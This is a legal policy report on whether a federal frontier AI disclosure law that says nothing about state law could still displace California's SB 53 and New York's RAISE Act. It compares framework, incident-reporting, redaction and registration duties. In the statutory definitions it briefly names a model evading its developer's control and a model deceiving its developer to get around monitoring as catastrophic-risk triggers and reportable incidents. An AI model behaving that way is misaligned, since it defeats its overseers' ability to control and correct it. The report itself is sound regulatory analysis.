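# Could a federal frontier AI disclosure law displace California's and New York's duties without saying so?

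## Federal preemption and why silence does not settle it

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the U.S. Constitution. Suppose Congress passes a statute on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a set computing threshold. Each company must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to a federal agency. Congress writes nothing about the states. California, which already imposes both kinds of duty, keeps enforcing them, and a developer asks a federal court to stop it. The developer might win even though no provision of the federal statute expressly displaces California's law.

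As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no frontier AI disclosure law, though its members have proposed several. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described one of them, H.R. 9925, as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. An earlier bipartisan House draft would have expressly preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in late 2025, and by October 2026 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed three states with such laws. The third is Illinois, whose July 2026 act mirrors the other two, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Much of what holds for California and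 New York would therefore probably hold for Illinois. Before signing the act, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. If Congress does pass a law, courts will have to decide what happens to the laws that states passed in the meantime.

### The Supremacy Clause and the four kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". It binds the judges of every state to them, even against that state's own constitution and laws. The clause settles which law prevails in a conflict but contains no test for telling when a conflict exists. The Supreme Court has worked out the tests over many decades. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer from the Congressional Research Service,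 sort the results into four kinds:

- Express preemption: Congress states in the statute that certain state laws give way. A state cannot make the manufacturer of a weedkiller add a warning to the label, because the federal pesticide statute forbids states to add labeling requirements of their own.
- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains for the states. A city cannot write its own noise rules for the jets that pass over it, even if they match the federal ones.
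- Impossibility preemption: nobody can obey both laws at once. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade those with less than 8%, a grocer could not lawfully sell any avocado there.
- Obstacle preemption: a company could obey both laws, but the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to achieve. Federal regulators let carmakers choose among several safety devices so that the industry will try them all, and a state insists on one.

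The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) showed again how an express preemption clause can protect a company. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and the federal statute bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal requirements. The justices held, 7 to 2, that this clause defeated Durnell's claim. As Adkins and colleagues explain, clauses worded this way displace state law even where a company could comply with both sets of rules. If Congress put one into a frontier AI statute, a developer could defeat a California duty within the clause's scope just by showing that the duty adds to the federal requirements.

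A developer has no such shortcut under a silent statute, meaning a federal statute with neither an express preemption clause nor a savings clause (a provision that preserves some or all state law) covering the state duty in question. Unless the developer can persuade a court that Congress took over the whole field, it has to prove a conflict, either impossibility or obstacle (together called implied conflict preemption). The Court has described impossibility as a "demanding defense", and two duties to disclose seldom contradict each other as directly as the avocado rules do, so most of the argument would probably be about obstacles.

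### The obstacle test, floors and ceilings

The standard wording of the obstacle test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the registration of foreign nationals. A state law is preempted if it "stands as an obstacle to the accomplishment and execution of the full purposes and ...". The Court used the same words four years later in *Hill v. Florida*, which concerned a Florida rule requiring a union's business agent to satisfy a state board that he met the state's standards. Congress had wanted workers to have full freedom in choosing who bargained for them, but Florida's rule substituted the state's judgment for theirs, a conflict the Court thought too plain to need elaboration.

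Few cases are that easy. A judge applying the test must decide what Congress was trying to achieve and then how badly the state law gets in the way, and lawyers can argue about both. Judges have looked for the purpose in the statute's text and structure and sometimes in its legislative history. According to Adkins and colleagues, state laws have failed the test when they broke up a federal system that Congress meant to be uniform, made it harder for people to enforce a federal right, or demanded more than the maximum Congress intended. The Court has also warned lower courts against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into whether a state law is merely in tension with federal goals, so some friction between the two laws is not enough to displace the state's.

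A federal requirement can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum pays the higher amount. The pesticide clause sets a ceiling for labels. Congress can say in the statute which it is setting. When it does not, a court has to infer the answer. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court inferred a ceiling from the history and purposes of a federal car safety rule.

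For disclosure duties, the inference about Congress's purpose could decide the case. If a federal statute gave developers thirty days to report an incident and a state gave them ten, a developer could obey both by reporting within ten days, so the impossibility argument would fail. If Congress only wanted to ensure that reports arrived within thirty days, the state's shorter deadline would not interfere with that purpose. But if Congress chose thirty days so that companies would investigate properly before telling anyone, the state deadline would force them to report before they had done so, and an obstacle argument would become plausible. The federal deadline would be the same in both cases, and Congress may have left little or no record of why it chose thirty days.

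### Why silence leaves the question open

Courts do not treat a federal statute's silence on preemption as conclusive evidence that Congress meant to leave state law in place. The Supremacy Clause itself displaces state law that conflicts with federal law, and an express preemption clause mainly lets Congress also displace state laws that do not conflict. Judges therefore look for conflict whether or not the statute has such a clause, and *Geier* established that they do so even when the clause does not cover the state law at issue.

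The federal statute in *Hines*, the Alien Registration Act of 1940, did not explicitly preclude state regulation, according to a reference entry on the case, *Hines v. Davidowitz (1941)* (2006). The federal government, arguing against Pennsylvania's registration law, conceded that neither the debates in Congress nor the committee reports clarified what was to happen to state laws. Pennsylvania argued, much as California would today, that the two laws did not conflict because a foreign national could register with both governments. The state also pointed out that it had acted in 1939, a year before Congress.

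Neither point saved the Pennsylvania law. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that the two statutes had the same basic subject but different requirements. Pennsylvania required annual registration, a one-dollar fee and an identification card that the holder had to show to any police officer on demand. The federal act required a single registration with fingerprints, kept the files secret and required no card. The Court held that the federal act, together with the immigration and naturalization laws, formed a comprehensive scheme that barred enforcement of the Pennsylvania law.

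*Hines* closely parallels AI disclosure in some respects, since in both a state began collecting information before Congress did, and a later federal statute called for similar information on different terms. But the decision relied heavily on national power over foreign affairs, which the Court described as full and exclusive, and later decisions have treated it as a field preemption case. A state could fairly reply that publishing a safety framework is far removed from immigration.

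*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) has the same strength and weakness for a developer as the first case. Massachusetts had restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, and Congress had also imposed sanctions. The state argued that the two laws shared a goal. As Adkins and colleagues recount, the Court still found the state law an obstacle to the federal one, because Congress had limited the economic pressure to a chosen range and let the President adjust it, and the state's extra pressure interfered with both choices. A developer could similarly argue that Congress had calibrated how much companies must reveal. It would need evidence that Congress had done so, and it would lack the diplomatic stakes that helped decide *Crosby*. In response to the case, Congress explicitly permitted state sanctions laws in some later statutes, including one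 on Iran in 2010.

However, when a federal law is silent on preemption, a developer cannot claim it based on just any federal interest. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a former soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued the military contractor that employed the attacker through a subcontractor. The lower courts threw the suit out as preempted because it arose from combat activities. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because no provision of the Constitution or of any federal statute expressly displaced the claim, and the military had not authorized the conduct at issue. Quoting an older case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that there is no preemption "in vacuo", without a constitutional text or a federal statute behind it.

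*Hencely* left implied preemption in place, and a federal disclosure statute would give a developer the statutory text that the contractor in that case lacked. The decision suggests that the developer would have to identify a particular duty or right in that statute and show how California's law conflicts with it. A general appeal to national leadership in AI, or to the convenience of one rulebook, would probably not be enough.

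### Why field preemption is the weaker argument

Field preemption would help a developer much more, because it would bar all state regulation of the subject, including laws that merely repeat the federal one. A disclosure statute alone is a weak basis for it. The Supreme Court has refused to infer that Congress occupied a field just because a federal scheme is detailed, and a law that only requires companies to publish and report leaves most of the subject unregulated, including how developers must test their models and who is liable when a model causes harm. Nuclear safety, one of the fields the Court recognizes, has a strict federal licensing regime, and even there the Court has let injured workers bring state claims.

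### The presumption against preemption

California could also argue that a judge should start from the presumption against preemption. Under this rule of interpretation, courts do not read a federal statute to displace the states' historic police powers "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Police powers are a state's general powers to govern, including for public health, safety and welfare. The wording goes back to a 1947 decision on grain warehouses, *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.*, in which the Court still found much of the state law preempted.

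The presumption against preemption seems well suited to a silent statute, since a purpose that Congress never mentioned is hard to call clear and manifest, but courts have applied it inconsistently. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone of preemption law and relied on it in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug warnings. The Court then found state claims about generic drug labels preempted in 2011 and 2013, and Adkins and colleagues count the 2013 decision among several preemption rulings that never mentioned the presumption. A court may also rule against preemption without citing it. Eric Alexander, a lawyer who writes on drug and device litigation, observed that the Supreme Court majority in *Hencely* could have cited the presumption to support its result but did not, though he added that the omission might matter only to specialists (Alexander 2026).

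The presumption has two possible exceptions. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. This exception should not affect a silent statute, which has no such clause to interpret. The second exception might. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about rules for oil tankers, the Court declined to presume in the states' favor because the federal government had long had a significant role in maritime commerce. In *Wyeth*, the Court seemed to retreat from that position, explaining that the presumption depends on the historic presence of state law and does not require an absence of federal regulation.

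Neither the federal government nor the states have a long history of regulating frontier AI, so whether the presumption against preemption applies may depend largely on how a judge describes the subject. If the subject is public safety, or what companies must tell the public about their products, the states have long regulated it and there is an obvious case for the presumption. If it is the national security risk of the most powerful AI models, a developer can reasonably argue that the states have no historic role for the presumption to protect.

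## The duties to compare: California, New York and a federal test statute

Whether a state duty conflicts with a federal one depends on the wording of both. California and New York have already written their duties. For the federal duties, this report uses part of a real bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Section 9 of the bill would expressly preempt state laws on the same subjects. Without that section, and without the licensing scheme and emergency powers in the sections just before it, the bill is an ordinary disclosure law. The test statute therefore consists of Sections 2 to 4 alone.

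One drawback of this choice is that the sponsors wrote those sections expecting section 9 to follow, so they had little reason to fit the federal duties around existing state law. A Congress that planned to say nothing about the states might have drafted the duties differently.

### Which developers and risks the states cover

California and New York define their main terms almost identically. Both set the computing threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and both include companies that have only started training such a model. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

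Those duties concern catastrophic risk. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
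- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside this definition, whatever the total harm.

### What SB 53 requires

California requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, but it breaks the law if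 it doesn't follow its published framework, so the duty goes somewhat beyond disclosure. It must review the framework every year and, within thirty days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new model before or when it deploys the model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

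Critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
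- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The injury requirement narrows the list considerably. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not trigger a report.

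Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. California exempts these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law.

The ban on false statements also applies outside these documents, so a company could break it in an interview or a blog post. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

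Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted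 the same way anyway.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still file model reports and incident reports, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York's amended version

A 2026 amendment repealed the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and replaced it with a new text, which appears in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. Hochul signed the Senate companion bill on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP's *The new frontier*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, described the New York law as closely aligned with California's, though the two began very differently.

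Most of California's and New York's duties are the same almost word for word: the ten framework topics, the thirty-day deadline for publishing a material change, the model report, the ban on false statements and the grounds for redaction. New York asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks how it "approaches" them. A regulator might use New York's wording to demand a fuller document, but a company can still publish one framework that satisfies both states.

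The incident deadline differs more. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California, including the injury requirement, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Under New York's law, reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has more power than its Californian counterpart. A developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement. The office can also write regulations, and the legislature invited it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring information about what happens after an incident. New York's duties could therefore grow without another vote, and a conflict with federal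 law that did not exist when Congress acted could appear later.

New York adds a registration duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, contacts and major owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the developer transfers ownership of the model. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

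Penalties for violating the main duties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large developers. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Earlier versions also contained whistleblower protections and a third-party audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the final act has neither.

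### What the test statute would require

The test statute uses the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations but a different measure of size. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. The spending figure includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. The bill's top tier, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, matters only for section 5 and is omitted here.

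**Framework.** Large developers would have to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, as in California and New York. The federal bill lists nine topics for the framework. Unlike the state laws, it has no separate entry for applying mitigations or for managing the risks of internal use, though it does cover how a developer decides whether to use a model internally. Regulations might add both, because Section 3 directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days. Section 4 does not itself require developers to meet those minimums, but according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, developers' frameworks would have to meet them.

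**Audit.** Each year a large developer would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie payment to the results. Within thirty days of receiving the audit report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* notes that Illinois's 2026 law makes audits mandatory from 2028.

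**Model report.** Every frontier developer would publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The required contents closely follow the state lists. Unlike the state laws, the test statute would let a developer postpone the public report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer could wait until the first ordinary deployment, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report on time.

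The federal ban on false statements covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a model report. A misleading statement in an interview, or a false claim in the developer's framework, would break state law but not the federal ban.

**Redactions.** The federal test statute would permit redactions on every ground in the state laws and one more, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could therefore hide how a safeguard works even if the details are not a trade secret and publishing them would not endanger anyone, which state law might not allow. But a company that redacts would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which neither state requires.

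**Incidents and internal use.** A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If death or serious injury is imminent, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The federal definition drops the injury requirement, so developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. An earlier discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan gave developers 15 days, as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would also have to summarize their assessments of internal-use risk every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts.

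**Registration.** Large developers would file a disclosure statement every year and pay a fee. The required details largely match New York's, including the 5% ownership threshold for private companies.

Under the test statute, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and those who did could sue in their own right for breaches of section 4. They would have to notify the U.S. Attorney General, normally before filing. The U.S. Attorney General could intervene, and a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's suit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and it applies to frontier developers of every size. The bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in the earlier draft.

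The federal duties would begin at different times. The framework, first audit engagement and registration would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers could not submit them until it existed. Section 4 sets no delayed start for model reports, so they would seem to be due from enactment. For most of the first year, the state framework duties would apply with no federal duty to compare them with.

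| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Test statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Same as California | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending over 36 months |
| Framework | Large developers; ten topics | Large developers; same ten topics, "in detail" | Large developers; nine topics, with federal minimums to follow |
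| Model report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same as California | All frontier developers; later publication allowed for some confidential deployments |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Stolen weights or lost control | Reportable if death or bodily injury results | Same as California | Reportable without injury |
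| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
| False statements | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Same as California | Knowing falsehoods in a model report |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Same as California | Same grounds plus risk-prevention mechanisms; unredacted copy to the Under Secretary |
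| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | None |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a fee |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | Framework, audit and registration one year after enactment |

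### A developer that only the states treat as large

A company can owe a duty under state law without a matching federal duty because the size tests differ. Suppose a business software company earns $2 billion a year and has spent $600 million on AI development over the past 36 months. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in California and New York.

California and New York would both treat it as a large frontier developer, since its revenue is four times their threshold. It would owe them a framework, internal-use summaries and a model report that includes its risk assessments, and it would have to register in New York. Under the test statute, it easily meets the revenue threshold but falls $400 million short on spending, so it would be an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to publish a model report and report incidents within 72 hours, but it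 would not need a framework, an audit, internal-use summaries or registration.

The company could argue that Congress had decided to spare businesses with modest AI spending, and that the states were undoing that decision. The states could reply that the definition settles only who owes the federal duties. Section 3 offers the company some support. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds, and directs that official to set them so that the law covers the companies whose work poses a catastrophic risk and no others. A threshold set on that basis looks like a judgment about which companies are dangerous. But this instruction applies to the Under Secretary's later changes, and the text doesn't explain how Congress would have chosen the original $1 billion threshold.

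If the Under Secretary raised the computing threshold to 10^27 operations, the company would leave the federal scheme but keep every state duty. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so later regulations could only put more companies in this position. Conversely, a young laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the test statute but not under either state law.

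California has a partial remedy. Starting in 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, and its recommendations must align with federal definitions as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. But the legislature can ignore these recommendations, so a federal change would not automatically change California's thresholds.

### Where state law defers to federal law

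Both states let a regulator accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own. In California the process works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its aim must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
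2. A developer tells the office that it will comply through the federal rule.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats its own incident-reporting duty as met. If the developer misses the federal standard, it violates California law too.
4. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, the office must withdraw the regulation.

The test statute would probably qualify under California's standard. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, and it covers thefts and losses of control in which nobody is hurt, which California leaves out. It should also meet New York's standard, since New York has the same deadline and an almost identical trigger. New York's process also requires the developer to send the state office a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original.

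A designation under these provisions would remove much of a developer's argument that the incident-reporting duties conflict. The developer could hardly complain of two deadlines and two sets of forms if one federal filing satisfied California, or if one filing and a copy satisfied New York. It might still object that Congress wanted only a few federal officials to see these reports, because section 4 requires the Under Secretary to limit access to officials who need to know. That objection looks weak because the same section makes the reports available to any state attorney general who asks for them.

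The deferral provisions are of limited help to the states. Each regulator "may" designate a federal law but does not have to, so the state deadline stays in force until the regulator acts. The provisions also cover only incident reports. Neither state lets compliance with a federal law substitute for the duties on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries or false statements.

The deference provisions may even give developers a new argument. Once California has accepted the federal rule, a company that files its federal report late could owe a state penalty. Under the test statute, a state attorney general suing over the same late report would have to give notice, and would have to wait if the federal government sued. California's own law requires neither, so the company could argue that the state was enforcing federal law while avoiding the limits Congress had placed on state enforcement.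 The argument seems plausible, though it attacks the extra penalty more than the duty to report. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, calls it unclear whether the option to defer would reduce some or all of the risk of preemption or other federal challenges.

SB 53 contains two broader concessions that the RAISE Act lacks. One is that SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The word "strictly" suggests that a contract that merely made disclosure awkward would not be enough. If a defense agency bought early access to a new model under a contract forbidding any public report on it, the test statute would allow the developer to postpone the report, and SB 53's contract clause would probably excuse the developer from California's reporting duty. In New York the developer would have to rely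 on national security redactions, perhaps very heavy ones.

The other concession is that SB 53 "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This gives a developer almost nothing, because the Supremacy Clause would already displace any preempted duty. The phrase "to the extent" may help the state a little, since it limits displacement to the duty that conflicts and leaves the others in force. New York's act has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it. That clause would probably lead to the same result. Neither clause defines when a federal law preempts a state duty, so a judge would have to work that out from the federal statute.

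## Checking whether the federal statute is silent

A court would start with the federal statute's provisions on state law, because an express preemption clause can settle the case for the developer and a savings clause can make the developer's case much harder. Counsel has to check for both clauses duty by duty, since the statute could expressly displace California's incident reporting requirement and still be silent on the state's whistleblower rules.

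### Reading a bill for its effect on the states

Preemption clauses differ in what they forbid states to do, which laws they cover and how long they last. The reach of a savings clause can depend on whether it begins "nothing in this Act" or "nothing in this section". The exceptions in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, like those in the June draft that preceded it, use the narrower "nothing in this section", so they limit only the preemption section. A state law within an exception could therefore still conflict with the disclosure duties in section 4, and a developer could bring an implied preemption claim against it.

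Provisions that affect state law can appear outside the section on that subject. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a section 9 titled "Relationship to State laws", but section 5 would also affect state law. It would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the largest developers' safeguards, and make them immune from suit under state and federal law if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Injured people could sue them only under federal law, for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

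Other phrases are weaker evidence about preemption than they seem. Section 8 makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but that exclusivity binds only federal agencies and officials, including the President. Section 4, which is part of the test statute, lets developers redact their reports to comply with "Federal or State law". Its drafters evidently expected some state laws to go on binding developers, which is mild evidence against field preemption, but the section doesn't identify those laws.

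### The June draft and "specifically regulating"

Obernolte and Trahan's first joint proposal was a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The words "continue in effect" cover laws already on the books. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Section 121 would exempt laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, and any powers the Act gives the states.

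Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said publicly that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but the text fits that description poorly. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state duty to publish a framework about those decisions arguably regulates development. But an incident report about a model already on sale concerns events after deployment, so a state could argue that section 121 does not displace its reporting duty.

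In other respects the draft might have displaced more than its sponsors described. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, pointed out that no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which covers any state law with a connection to the subject, but arguably broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal spam email law, which covers only state laws that name the subject in their text. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated a California ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses, whose operations the state had no power to regulate.

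Under that approach, Bullock thought the June draft would almost certainly displace Texas's general AI statute, a Colorado law on automated decisions and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. It might also displace child safety rules for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock favored replacing the state frontier laws with an equivalent federal regime, but opposed the draft as written because it would preempt much more than those laws.

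### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. Under section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- **Risk transparency:** a developer's disclosure, to anyone, of how it manages catastrophic risks, how its models performed in tests for those risks, or relevant facts about the models themselves.
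- **Auditing and verification:** outside assessment of a developer's risk management, including any approval or registration that a state makes a condition of developing or releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting:** reports to any government body about safety or security incidents and similar events.

Section 9 leaves states free to apply general laws that don't target AI developers, to protect minors, and to set rules for their own purchase and use of AI. They may also regulate deployers and users of AI systems, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. AB 2013 would probably survive, since a list of training data sources usually has little to do with catastrophic risk.

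The clause has no expiry date. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to this and to displacing state laws immediately when the federal market for independent verification would take years to set up. There is a similar gap for frameworks. If section 9 displaced SB 53 on the first day, a developer could take its framework off its website and have no duty to replace it until the federal requirement began a year later. The group also worried that loose drafting might extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

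### Does "new" cover laws already in force?

All of this assumes that section 9 covers SB 53, but section 9 forbids only "new substantive obligations", and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. California would argue that an obligation is new only if a state imposes it after the federal law passes. That is the most natural meaning of "new". The drafting history also supports California, because the sponsors had seen the phrase "continue in effect" in June and left it out in July. The word "enforce" would still have a purpose on this reading, since it would stop a state from applying a law that it passed later despite the ban.

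A developer would answer that a state duty is "new" if it adds to the federal duties, no matter when the state imposed it. The clause would then work much like the pesticide provision in *Durnell*. A state could keep a duty that merely repeated a federal one, but the clause would displace SB 53's broad ban on false statements and probably its requirement of separate reports to a California office. The developer might also argue that "new" means anything beyond the general law that applied to AI companies before states began writing special rules for them, which would make all of SB 53's disclosure duties new.

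The sponsors' stated aims favor the developer. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, who supported the bill, praised it for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards. California's reading would leave the three existing frontier laws in place and prevent every other state from enacting similar ones. Congress did something similar in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new taxes on internet access, but that act explicitly exempted states that already taxed it.

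I expect a court would lean toward reading "new" as additional to the federal duties, because that reading gives the word an effect and fits the bill's purpose. It would be a close call, though, and Congress could settle it with one sentence. Even if California won, some state rules could still be preempted. New York's office could issue a regulation in 2028 under a law signed in 2026, and Illinois's audit duty also begins in 2028. A court would have to decide whether an obligation dates from the statute, the regulation or the day it first binds anyone.

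### The proposals of November and December

Trahan's revisions of November 19, 2026 would instead keep stronger state rules and displace weaker ones. Two more proposals followed in the next weeks: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws and called this a remarkable political shift.

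It may be hard to tell which state rules are stronger than the federal ones. If the revised FRONTIER Act kept July's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, California's 15-day deadline would look weaker, but its ban on false statements would look stronger. The redaction rules are harder to compare. SB 53 gives developers fewer grounds for hiding text, so the public learns more, but so might someone trying to defeat a safeguard. Whether that makes it the stronger rule depends on whether the aim is openness or security. Other state rules will be different without being clearly stronger or weaker, such as one that requires different information about the same incident. Unless Congress said how to treat those, a court would have to return to implied preemption.

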